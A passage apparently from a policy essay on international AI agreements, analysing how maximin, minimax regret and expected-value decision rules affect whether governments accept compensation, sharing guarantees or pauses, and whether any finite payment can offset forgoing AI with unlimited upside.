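### Deals between governments with different rules

A deal can be easier to reach when the parties use different rules. Suppose the payer uses maximin and its worst case is loss of control. Promising a partner 200 if the windfall occurs doesn't make the deal worse for the payer under maximin, as long as paying leaves it no worse off than loss of control would. A partner that uses minimax regret needs exactly this promise.

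Different decision rules can also prevent a deal. Help worth 20 if breakout occurs would satisfy a government with a floor of −20, but wouldn't reduce the compensation required by one using minimax regret. Negotiators who had just reached agreement with the first government might mistake the second's refusal for bad faith.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that a guarantee of 20 per cent of power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. A maximin government would agree, as would an expected-value government that put less value on each further unit of power. An expected-value government that valued every unit equally would be indifferent. A government using minimax regret would refuse the guarantee, because accepting it could leave the government 80 percentage points worse off than racing and winning, whereas racing and losing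 would leave it only 20 points worse off than accepting. It would require a guarantee of at least half, which no more than two governments could receive.

Sharing also reduces the winner's advantage. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the smaller that advantage is, the less harm states need to expect from losing control before they prefer to pause. This threshold differs between the leader and the follower, so the same promise to share could be enough for one but not the other. If both already expect enough harm to prefer a pause, neither needs compensation.

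### Whether any finite payment is enough

If AI's potential is unlimited, it might seem that no finite payment could ever make up for forgoing it. Under expected value, this is true if three conditions hold:

- The average gain from developing is infinite, and the average loss is not.
- The government gives each further unit of gain its full value.
- The transfer is a sum that the parties fix in advance.

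Minimax regret leads to the same result when the possible gains are unlimited but the possible losses are limited. Ending the agreement after five years doesn't change this. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the delay still loses about 14 per cent of the gain, and 14 per cent of an unlimited gain is also unlimited.

If the losses are unlimited too, neither rule gives an answer. If further gains matter less and less, a finite payment can be enough, but it may be far more than anyone could afford. In the earlier example based on Jones's work, lowering the chance of extinction from 5 to 0.1 per cent raises the consumption needed under restraint from about 2.9 to about 143 times today's level.

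The payment could also grow with the windfall. The payment suggested earlier, equal to the windfall minus 100, would work. A fixed share would not be enough, because even 90 per cent of an unlimited gain leaves an unlimited shortfall.

A government that uses maximin or a floor needs protection rather than money when money cannot improve the outcome that worries it, such as conquest by a rival.

Chen describes a case in which no finite price for AI shares would balance supply and demand, because AI developed by others would make households so much poorer that they would give up almost anything for insurance. A country facing that prospect should ask for shares rather than cash. However, shares and other payments that grow with the windfall could not pay off while a treaty stopped every country from developing AI.
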